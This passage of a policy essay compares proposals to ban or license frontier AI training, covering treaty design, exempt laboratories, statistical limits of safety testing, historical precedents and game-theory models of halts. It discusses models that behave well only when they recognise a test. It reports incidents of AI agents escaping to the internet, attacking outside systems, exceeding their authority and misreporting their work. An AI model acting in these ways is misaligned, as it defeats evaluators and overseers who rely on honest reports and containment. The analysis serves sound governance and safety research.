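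Below the ban's compute threshold, the agreement would work as a licensing system. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would show the technical body its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese official's approval for a run that might cost less than $1 million. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The agreement includes safeguards against copying data, but companies would surely object to letting a rival government see their methods at all.

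The ban also has exceptions. The technical body could authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for medical uses, driverless cars, safety testing and anything else the director-general considered safe, unless the United States or China vetoed them. Any developer could apply for these exceptions, which depend on the kind of work, whereas a reserved licence depends on who the developer is. Nothing in the draft would prevent the director-general from granting exceptions to only one or two trusted laboratories, which would weaken this distinction.

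To keep the training limits effective, the agreement would also restrict four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites
- improvements in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each project as either banned or controlled, and would monitor the controlled ones. Governments could not fund banned research or allow anyone to publish or teach it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. But American courts never settled whether such a rule violates free speech, which weakens the precedent. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine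 that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

Inspectors would check people as well as chips. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. This is more feasible than it sounds, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group working on an unusual method might not need a famous researcher or many chips.

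The agreement would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A country could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country would face at most twenty inspections a year. But the council must approve them by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The agreement would rely instead on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive all the technical body's information.

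If any country, inside or outside the agreement, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines. Governments are likely to be reluctant to accept that last condition, and one that had decided to race would probably ignore it.

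The agreement would have no expiry date, and its articles set no conditions for ending it. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest that researchers would first need a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and there would have to be a "globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeded with caution. That project sounds much like MAGIC, but MIRI's researchers would create it at the end of a halt that might last decades, while Hausenloy and colleagues would create it at the start. The United States and China could also end the halt whenever they both chose to, because the council alone can amend the agreement.

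### Is an exempt laboratory safe?

One critic of the 2023 proposals thinks the exemption for MAGIC is a very bad idea. The critic argues that a compute cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and making a laboratory international does not give it that knowledge. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. MAGIC should not exceed a cap either if doing so might be dangerous. The critic also thinks people would accept a rule without exceptions, but not one that lets a "more responsible" group do something dangerous.

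The objection to low compute caps applies to bans as well. A country that wants a better model for its army will resent a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP whether or not MAGIC exists. The claim about public acceptance is also too strong. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 191 parties accept that five countries may have nuclear weapons and the rest may not. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left, but most countries preferred an unequal rule to none. It helped that the five already had the weapons and promised to work towards disarmament.

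The critic's argument about high lines is harder to answer. The best reply is that danger depends on a model's size, but also on how fast developers go, how well they guard their work, and whether they can stop. MAGIC would have no competitors, so it could take small steps and wait when something looked wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that every training run above the line has a 1% chance of producing a system that escapes human control. If ten companies each do four runs a year, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If one laboratory does two runs a year, the chance is about 2%. It therefore matters who does the work, even if an international laboratory is no better at any single run.

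But after twenty years the laboratory will also have done forty runs, and its total risk will be the same 33%. Going slowly only postpones the danger unless the laboratory learns to make each run safer. If every run taught it enough to halve the risk of the next, the total would stay below 2% however many runs it did. However, each new model would be more capable than the last, which tends to raise the risk. So the case for the exemption depends on whether safety research would lower the risk faster than growing capability raised it, and nobody has good evidence on that.

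Aguirre gives the reply some support. He thinks people could still stop AGI from developing into superintelligence, especially if AGI were centralised and its controllers felt no pressure to race. In a footnote he endorses *A Narrow Path*, which he reads as a proposal to send all frontier work through one international body, though he expects it to need more political will than his own plan. But he argues that no institution today could house such a project without "inviting immediate attack" from governments that feared it.

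Security is the weakest part of the reply. Guards and locked rooms protect a model from thieves, but the critic worries that the model itself will get out, as one of OpenAI's internal models did in September 2026 when it reached the internet without permission. Containment also gets harder as models get better at hacking. A dangerous model is a problem even if it stays inside, because, as Aguirre warns, there is enormous pressure to use a powerful system once somebody has built it at great cost.

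The reply is strongest for work that does not go beyond existing capability. After studying existing models, MAGIC's first goal would be to build equally capable ones that people could understand and control. These would probably add little danger, because similar models would already be in use around the world. The work could be very valuable, but MIRI's agreement would mostly forbid it because it would need more than 10²⁴ FLOP and training methods not on the approved list. The director-general could make an exception, but either the United States or China could veto it.

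For models somewhat above the existing level, slow steps and the freedom to stop would lower the risk by an amount that is hard to estimate. For superintelligence they are not enough, at least for now, because a single mistake might be impossible to reverse and no one knows which step would go too far. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would be better if it gave MAGIC its own ceiling, which MAGIC could raise only with outside consent. As written, the proposal includes a rule for when MAGIC should stop but no fixed limit on how far it may go.

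### Smallpox and nerve gas

Governments have combined a ban with a small exception before. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their stocks of the virus or gave them up. Since the mid-1980s only two sites at a time have had permission to keep it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and an institute in Russia. Russia moved its stock from a Moscow institute to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994. A WHO committee must approve the two sites' research with the live virus, which covers vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and WHO teams inspect both sites about every two years. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genetic code. These rules come from WHO and resolutions by its member states, so they have less legal force than a treaty.

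The exception has outlasted its original purpose. In 1996 the member states agreed that the two laboratories should destroy the virus by June 1999. In 1999 they allowed more research and postponed the destruction to 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they extended the permission with no end date. An exempt AI laboratory might last just as long, since there will always be another experiment worth doing. The ban has also had gaps. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox in a storage room near Washington, and in 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered by post.

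The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much more precise limits. It bans chemical weapons, but lets members make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against an attack. The main limits are:

| What a country may do | Limit |
|---|---|
| Hold these chemicals for all permitted purposes together | 1 tonne |
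| Make them at its one main facility | Vessels of at most 100 litres each, and 500 litres in total |
| Make them for protective purposes at one other facility | 10 kg a year |
| Make them at other approved facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each |
| Make them in laboratories for the same three purposes, without declaring it | Less than 100 g a year each |

If all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention held the full tonne each is allowed, the total would be less than 0.3% of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members declared and have since destroyed. A few kilograms of sarin are enough to test gas masks but not to fight a war, so the quantity limit removes most of the military danger from the exception.

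Limiting quantity would not protect people from AI in the same way, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them almost for free. The closest equivalent is probably Aguirre's cap on how fast a system may run, together with a limit on how many copies MAGIC could run at once. Those limits would work only while the model stayed under MAGIC's control.

The two precedents also cover work on things that people already understood. Scientists knew what smallpox did before they restricted it to two laboratories, and the chemists at an approved facility make known poisons in order to defend against them. The precedents therefore support MIRI's exceptions, or an exemption for studying existing models, more than an exemption for building systems that nobody has seen before. A licence to breed a deadlier virus would be a closer match for building such systems, but WHO has not given one to either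 laboratory.

### Where the campaign for a ban stands

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, now leads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. He has not entirely given up the exempt laboratory. *A Narrow Path* places it after national prohibitions, and in its recent material ControlAI puts the prohibitions first and says little about what should follow. The wider movement has been more explicit about when a ban should end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by more than 100,000 people, calling for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. This ban is also conditional, but it allows no exempt laboratory in the meantime.

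ControlAI has had the most visible success in Britain. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its campaign. But the statement they supported calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which a licensing law would satisfy. The Labour government promised such rules in 2024 but has not yet introduced a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 to create an AI authority, but it would neither ban frontier training nor require a licence for it.

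Despite its name, the Ban Superintelligence Act, which has growing support among Democrats in the US Congress, would create a permit system. On the table's questions it looks more like a licence than a ban, because credential holders would continue some advanced work. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025 is less restrictive. It would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless they took part in government testing.

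Any of these laws would apply in only one country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, so they suggest starting with smaller steps. The two presidents could jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Later, their governments could notify each other before large training runs. Neither step would stop anyone from training a model, but the notices would give both governments some practice in checking each other's claims.

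## When the conditions are so strict that nobody can meet them

A licensing law has the same effect as a ban if the authority never grants a licence. But a lack of licence holders does not prove that the law is a de facto ban, because companies may not think the work is worth the cost. A law is a de facto ban on an activity over a given period if at least one capable developer wants a licence for it and no developer could get one in that time, whatever it did. The definition specifies a period because a condition nobody can meet in 2027 may be easy to meet in 2040, and an activity because the same law can allow some products under licence while in effect banning others.

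Developers could end up in this position for three reasons:

- Nobody can meet the standard yet. Every system that developers know how to build is more dangerous than the law allows, and only better engineering will change that.
- Nobody can prove that they meet the standard. Some systems may be safe enough, but their developers have no way to show it. They need better science more than safer systems.
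- The authority never decides. It may have too few staff, or its officials may fear blame for a mistake. Deadlines and a right of appeal could help, but research would not.

It is often hard to tell from a proposal which of these would apply. Aguirre's appendices to Keep the Future Human, for example, do not give the level of risk that an RT-3 safety case must stay below. If the authority accepted a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster, several companies might qualify. If it accepted 1 in a million, probably none would. The authority could switch between these limits without any change in the law. It is easier to tell with MAGIC, because nobody knows how to produce the proof of safety that Hausenloy and colleagues would require.

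### How many tests would it take?

Suppose the law allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model, on any one task, does something seriously harmful. The developer tests the model *n* times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate it cannot rule out is therefore the solution to

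(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A safety case can use this 3/*n* rule for its separate claims. To get *p* down to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and to get it down to 1 in a million, about 3 million.

| Permitted failure rate | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails | Staff time to check the clean trials, at an hour each |
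|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | about 4.7 million | 1,500 years |

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than staff time, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The developer could also use another AI system to check the results, but then it would have to show that the checker was reliable enough. If a trial fails and the developer fixes the fault, the corrected model counts as a different model and needs its own 30,000 trials. A company that retrains its model every few weeks might never finish the trials.

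Testing can also fail a system that meets the legal standard. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the legal limit, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 585,000. A law that accepted only test results would therefore be much stricter in practice than its stated limit.

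Nuclear regulators have the same problem and do not rely on testing alone. Proving by observation that a reactor meets the American limit on core meltdowns, 1 in 10,000 a year, would take 30,000 years of operation without a meltdown. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000 years, with at least five meltdowns. Engineers test pumps and valves many times, use physics to work out what happens when several of them fail together, and calculate the chance of that combination. Their calculations can be wrong, but they start from a good understanding of how a reactor works, and nobody understands large neural networks that well.

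### When a model may recognise a test

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes 300 versions of each of 100 situations, and the model reacts the same way to every version of a situation, the developer has only 100 independent results. These support a failure rate of 3%, not 1 in 10,000.

The problem is worse if the model can distinguish a test from real use. Suppose inspectors think there is a 2% chance that training has produced a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly at other times. A well-behaved model and a deceptive one would both pass a million tests, so the inspectors' estimate would stay at about 2%. More tests would not help the developer meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

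Tests are more useful if the deception is imperfect. Suppose the model fails to recognise 1 test in 1,000 and always misbehaves when that happens. The developer would then have a 95% chance of catching it within 3,000 trials. If the model missed only 1 test in 100,000, the same chance would require 300,000 trials. The developer does not know how good the model is at recognising tests, so it cannot know how many trials are enough. A number that was enough for one model may be too low for its more capable successor.

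The developer therefore needs some understanding of the system as well as test results. Researchers could study the model's internal workings for signs that it treats tests differently. They could also build tests from records of real use, which the model would find harder to recognise. The most practical method today is probably to limit what the model could do even if it misbehaved, for example by disconnecting it from the network. Engineers understand that kind of limit much better than they understand a neural network. But a company cannot disconnect a product that customers use to send email and buy things online. The same strict number might therefore be workable for research on an isolated cluster but amount to a ban on selling an agent that uses the internet.

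### Could today's developers pass?

OpenAI probably could not meet a strict containment standard, judging by its record in 2026. During a summer cybersecurity exercise, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Later investigations found that agents had also targeted United Nations and Australian government systems. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when an internal model reached the internet during training in September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

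Suppose a licence allowed agents to escape their environment in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. Under the same 95% test, a company with one escape could still plausibly claim to be within the limit if it had done more than about 500 runs. With three escapes, it would need more than about 8,000. A company might reach that number by counting every small experiment as a run, so the law would have to define a run.

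The exact condition would matter as much as the number. If the limit applied only to escapes that nobody noticed, the September incident would not count, because the monitors caught it. If the company had to stop a run within an hour of an escape, the same incident would be a violation.

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work.

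The decision is some evidence in favour of testing, because the tests found the problem before the public got the model. It also shows that evaluators need independent records, because a model may misreport its own actions. This model seems to have failed a standard that others could meet. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for later versions. That may take some time, because the company had also been trying to stop the model giving up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between making it more persistent and keeping it within its authority.

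Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did pass OpenAI's checks. The company released it even though it had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new weaknesses and attack secure systems without human help. The British government's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's standard therefore lets some models through and stops others, as a workable licence condition should, but an outside authority might have refused both. If newer models are more likely to exceed their authority, fewer of them will meet a fixed standard, but two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

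There is less public evidence about escapes at Anthropic. But if Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, as reported, the model would probably have failed Aguirre's condition that an RT-3 model resist malicious use.

OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, so a law requiring one as rigorous as a nuclear plant's would probably stop every frontier developer today, including any whose models were safe.

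A court could create such a rule without a new law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and has asked for an injunction against deploying new models without outside safety verification. The injunction's effect would depend on what the verifiers had to certify. They could report the results of agreed tests within weeks, but they might never be willing to certify that a model was safe.

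### The marijuana tax of 1937

The U.S. *Marihuana Tax Act* of August 1937 permitted trade in marijuana under conditions that hardly anyone could meet. Everyone who dealt in marijuana had to register and pay a yearly tax, which was $24 for importers and manufacturers and $3 for ordinary dealers. A registered buyer then paid $1 an ounce. Anyone else had to pay $100 an ounce and apply for an official form before buying.

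The law let unregistered people buy marijuana if they paid a very heavy tax. The Senate Finance Committee reported that the bill would raise revenue and "render extremely difficult" the purchase of marijuana for illicit use. Clinton Hester, a Treasury lawyer, told a House committee that the bill did not simply restrict sales to registered buyers because the Treasury feared that courts would find such a restriction unconstitutional.

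Paying the tax exposed the buyer to prosecution. The buyer had to give the names and addresses of both parties on forms that state and local officials could inspect, and by late 1965 possession was apparently a crime in all fifty states. That December, customs officers in Texas found marijuana in the car of Timothy Leary, a well-known advocate of psychedelic drugs, and a jury convicted him of not paying the tax. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because paying would have forced him to incriminate himself. The government conceded that apparently no unregistered person had ever tried to pay in advance. It also argued that the law had always prohibited unregistered people from buying, although in 1950 it had told the same court that the law only taxed their purchases. The court decided that Congress had meant such sales to be "taxed, not forbidden".

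In *Minor v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court cited government figures showing only about 83 registered marijuana dealers in the whole country in 1967, against about 400,000 people registered under the Harrison Narcotics Act, which covered opium and coca products. Part of the difference was demand, since doctors used morphine and had little use for marijuana. But the court observed that when a seller's customer was unregistered, complying with the law meant "simply that he cannot sell at all".

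The Harrison Act worked as a licence for some drugs and a ban on others. Hundreds of thousands of registered people could lawfully buy morphine. In 1956 Congress made everyone who lawfully held heroin surrender it and allowed its use only in approved scientific research, so no registration permitted trade in it.

People could comply with the marijuana tax only by confessing to breaking another law. A licence for advanced AI could create a similar problem. Developers would have to report past incidents to get a licence, and Aguirre's liability rules include criminal penalties for executives in the most egregious cases. A company that has had an incident might then prefer not to apply, and the authority would never learn about it. Congress could avoid this by barring prosecutors from using what companies report in their applications.

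The history of hemp, the same plant grown for fibre and seed, shows how much depends on officials. According to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, the 1937 act also required hemp growers to register and obtain licences. When the Second World War cut off imported fibres, the government started an emergency programme to grow hemp, and production peaked in 1943 and 1944. After the war, imports resumed, officials reimposed the restrictions, and the last small fibre industry, in Wisconsin, ended in 1958.

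The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Hemp* points out that the drug law that replaced the tax act allowed people to grow hemp if they had a permit from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). For decades, however, the DEA refused to issue permits for commercial crops. Canada licensed 259 farmers to grow hemp in 1998, and by June 1999 it had issued 674 licences for the next season. American farmers could therefore have grown hemp safely but lacked permission.

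The DEA has also shown that an authority can block an activity by leaving applications undecided. For decades the University of Mississippi was the only authorised grower of marijuana for American research. In August 2016 the agency invited others to apply, and more than two dozen did. It approved none of them until 2021.

### American reactors after 1978

Critics of safety regulation often cite the nuclear industry. According to a May 2025 executive order from President Trump (Federal Register, 2025), companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978. Only two of the reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. Utilities continued building after 1978 under earlier authorisations, and the number of reactors in operation rose from about 70 in the late 1970s to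 a peak of 112 in 1990.

The government blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) criticizes its "overly risk-averse culture". The order adds that the commission charges applicants by the hour, so it collects more if a review takes longer. But Congress sets the commission's budget, which weakens the incentive to prolong reviews. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues that since 1975 the commission has worked almost entirely to prevent or delay new plants, while France, Canada, South Korea and China kept building them.

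Cost and demand also explain much of the decline in reactor building. Growth in electricity use slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, and borrowing became more expensive. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They made many of these decisions before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which led to much stricter rules. For nearly thirty years afterwards, no utility applied to build a new reactor, so nobody knows whether the commission would have approved one.

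There is better evidence from the 2010s. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed fourteen large reactors at eight sites, but their owners finished only the two at Vogtle. That project got its licence about four years after applying, then took eleven more years to open its first reactor. It cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. In South Carolina the owners of two other licensed reactors gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) argues more generally that investors will not pay for further construction unless nuclear policies also let them get their money back.

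Regulation and cost are hard to separate because delay is expensive. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8% interest and a new rule delays its plant by five years, it owes another $2.3 billion before it sells any electricity. A regulator can therefore make a reactor unaffordable without refusing it a licence. Still, the fourteen licences show that American reactor licensing was not a ban in practice in the 2010s. It may have been close to one earlier, when the prospect of a long and uncertain review would have discouraged utilities that already had little reason to build.

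The order also tries to limit how long reviews take. Power Magazine reports that the order gives the commission 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing plant may keep operating. Deadlines would help applicants for an AI licence only if the law also said what happened when the regulator missed one. If the developer has to prove safety, a missed deadline would normally mean rejection, and a tired official could let applications lapse. If it meant approval, a company could overwhelm a small staff with paperwork and wait for the deadline to pass.

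### A ban that avoids saying so?

Critics consider a licence that nobody can get a dishonest ban, because legislators avoid voting on whether to forbid the activity and companies spend money on applications that were bound to fail. Hester's testimony supports this reading of the marijuana tax, since he said openly that the Treasury had chosen a tax to avoid a constitutional challenge. The hemp programme also suggests that officials can relax an impossible condition when their own government wants the product. A government that found every private laboratory's safety case inadequate might accept a weaker one from its own military project.

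Defenders reply that under a licence, unlike under a simple ban, developers know what they must do to get approval. That is true of a rule such as "no more than one escape in 10,000 runs, shown by these kinds of evidence", but not of MAGIC's "provably safe" standard, which is undefined.

They also expect a licensing system to keep skilled teams and inspectors in place. That only partly happened in the American nuclear industry, where the commission kept its inspectors at the operating plants but companies stopped building reactors and lost much of their skill at it. This loss contributed to the delays at Vogtle. AI developers would keep more of their skill, because they could continue to train models below the threshold, where much of the work is the same.

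The defenders' third argument concerns the burden of proof, which decides the case when nobody can prove whether a model is safe. Suppose that experts' estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and no test can narrow the range. The model is blocked if the developer has to prove it safe, and allowed if the government has to prove it dangerous. A ban also puts the burden on anyone who wants to end it, but they have to persuade a legislature or the members of a treaty. A licence applicant has to persuade officials, who can study the evidence and approve the model without changing the law. Whether that is an advantage depends on how far people trust the officials.

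The defence works best if every known system really is too dangerous, because a standard that excludes them all is then doing its job. It does not excuse an authority that never decides. If the trouble is proof, the defence depends on whether anyone is trying to make proof possible. Several facts that outsiders could check would help to show which reading fits a particular scheme:

| What to check | Fits a ban that avoids saying so | Fits a demanding licence |
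|---|---|---|
| The standard | "Safe", with no definition | A stated limit on risk and a list of acceptable evidence |
| A trial application for an old, familiar model | It fails too | It passes, and riskier models fail |
| Refusals | No reasons, or new reasons each time | A list of what is missing, and better results for applicants who supply it |
| Delays | Silence with no appeal | A deadline, and a court or panel that can enforce it |
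| Research into the missing evidence | Nobody pays for it | Public money and some progress |
| Exceptions | Only for the government's own projects | The same conditions for every applicant |
| Approved applicants | There are none | There are some, even if several decide not to go ahead |

The trial application is especially useful because an authority could arrange one before the law took effect. It could ask a developer to write a safety case for a model of GPT-4's size, which millions of people have used for years. That record does not rule out a rare disaster, but it is more evidence than any new model will have. If even that application failed, the standard would mostly measure how hard it is to prove anything about a neural network, and legislators would know this before they voted.

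The number of approvals means little at first. An authority that licensed nobody in its first two years might have received only poor applications. If it had still licensed nobody after ten years, it would matter whether the later applications had come closer to passing. MAGIC's rule for expansion currently looks like a ban by most of these checks, since the proposal doesn't define proof, name a judge or set a deadline. Aguirre's RT-3 could be either a ban or a standard that developers can meet, depending on the risk level the authority chose and the evidence it accepted.

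## Whether a halt is easier to agree when only a few developers are licensed

An authority can block top-tier work by refusing every application, without the applicants' agreement. A halt is harder because it needs the agreement of developers already doing the work, or of governments that can order them to stop. One argument for a reserved licence is that three developers would agree to a halt more easily than ten.

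### Fewer parties to persuade

With three licence holders, a government would have three chief executives to persuade, and inspectors would have three companies' sites to check. If the governments behind the licence holders shared an off switch, as MacAskill proposes, they could enforce a decision within hours. Each developer would also want to know that every other developer had really stopped. Among *n* developers, the number of pairs is

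*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

which gives 3 pairs for three developers and 45 for ten. An inspector whom everyone trusted would shrink the difference, since ten developers need only ten lines of contact with one inspector. The pairs matter most when developers cannot agree on an inspector, as may well happen between American and Chinese companies.

If each developer has a 0.9 probability of complying with a halt, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9³ = 0.73 for three developers and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 for ten. For ten developers to have the same chance as three, each would need a probability of about 0.97.

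In practice developers would watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent. If they always made the same choice, ten would all comply as often as three. A reserved licence might also make each holder less willing to stop, because it would have more to lose. If each of the three became 70% likely to comply instead of 90%, the chance that all three complied would be about 0.34, assuming independent decisions. That is no better than the chance for ten ordinary developers who are each 90% likely to comply.

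The calculation also leaves out developers without a licence. If a scheme cut ten developers to three, the other seven would still have engineers and perhaps chips, and any of them could break a halt by secretly training above the threshold. If each of the seven stayed out with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten complied would be 0.35 again. With a probability of 0.99 for each of the seven, it would be 0.68. Limiting the number of licences therefore helps only if governments have already kept everyone else out, which is much of the difficulty of a halt.

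MacAskill argues in a note for Forethought that a monopoly would give the developer room to slow down, because the project's larger training runs would create a lead. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a threefold advantage gives a lead of log 3 ÷ log 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. A tenfold advantage gives about seventeen months. Rivals could catch up sooner by stealing weights or finding better algorithms, and the developer can use up the lead only once. The lead would let a developer pause without anyone's agreement, but it doesn't make a longer agreed halt any easier.

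### What keeps a halt going

Developers would also have to keep to a halt for months or years. Economists' simple model of how price-fixing cartels survive applies here.

Suppose *n* equal developers together gain *G* a month while the halt lasts, because they can keep selling their existing models without paying for a race. Each gets *G* ÷ *n*. If one secretly resumes work, its better models let it take all of *G* until the others find out, *k* months later. The halt then collapses and nobody gains anything more. Each developer values a gain in any month at *d* times the same gain a month earlier, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

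A developer that keeps to the halt gets

(*G* ÷ *n*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = *G* ÷ [*n*(1 − *d*)]

A developer that breaks it gets

*G*(1 + *d* + … + *d*ᵏ⁻¹) = *G*(1 − *d*ᵏ) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The halt holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Cancelling *G* and (1 − *d*) leaves 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *d*ᵏ, or

*d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

When there are more developers, each gets a smaller share of the gains from cooperating, so each must care more about the future to resist breaking the halt and taking everything now. Slow detection also makes cheating more tempting, because a developer that cheats keeps the full gain for more months.

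| Developers | Lowest *d* if the others find out after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.963 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.991 |

These monthly figures are harder to reach than they may look. No company discounts next month's profit by half, but *d* also includes the chance that the halt survives another month. If a developer thinks there is a 7% chance each month that the halt will end anyway, perhaps because a government changes its mind, *d* is at most 0.93. A halt between two developers could then hold if violations were detected within about nine and a half months. With five developers the limit would be about three months, and with ten only about six weeks. Inspectors could probably detect a violation at a declared data centre within any of these limits, but even nine and a half months might be too short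 to find a hidden cluster.

The developers' relative sizes also matter. A developer with a share *s* of the gain needs *d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − *s*, so the smallest is the most tempted to cheat. If three licence holders had 60%, 35% and 5% of the market, the smallest would need *d*ᵏ to be at least 0.95, whereas five equal developers would each need only 0.8. An authority could reduce the temptation by giving the smallest licence holder a larger share of the permitted work.

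All of this assumes that the others can punish a cheat by ending the arrangement. They can't if the cheat builds a system so powerful that nobody can compete with it again. The cheat then keeps *G* every month, worth *G* ÷ (1 − *d*) in total, which is always more than the share of that sum it would get by keeping to the halt. In that case even two developers could not sustain a halt, however patient they were.

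A less extreme case is that a cheat has some probability *w* of winning for good before the others find out. The condition becomes

(1 − *w*)*d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Even if developers are very patient and detection is almost instant, *w* can be no higher than 1/*n*, which is 50% for two developers, 20% for five and 10% for ten. Having few developers still helps, but not if they all believe that the first to automate AI research will win everything.

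Developers might also keep to a halt because they fear what they would build. Suppose a developer that breaks the halt is sure to win but expects, with probability *c*, to lose control of the system and end up with nothing. It will keep to the halt if *c* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50% for two developers and 90% for ten. Few company leaders publicly put the risk that high. The threshold would be lower for a developer that considered the disaster much worse than losing its business, as most people would.

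### The number of teams in a race

The best-known formal model of an AI race is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It is about the risks that competing teams take when there is no halt. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so being more careful makes a team less likely to win. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The "enmity" *e* ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

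If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, every team settles on

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 90% for ten. If skill matters more, with *μ* = 3, three teams take no risk at all, while ten still have a 70% chance of disaster. If *e* and *μ* stay the same, then, cutting ten developers to three makes the race much safer.

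The paper claims only that extra teams *can* increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. When enmity (*e*) is low, an extra team can reduce it. If each of *n* teams knows only its own ability, its equilibrium safety level is its ability divided by (*ne* − *e* + 1). At *e* = 0.05 and *μ* = 1, the risk falls from about 37% with two teams to about 32% with three, because the best of three teams is likely to be more able and can be more cautious.

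In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. This complicates licensing, which relies on reports and inspections. An authority could keep test results confidential, but during a halt the developers would need some of this information to trust each other.

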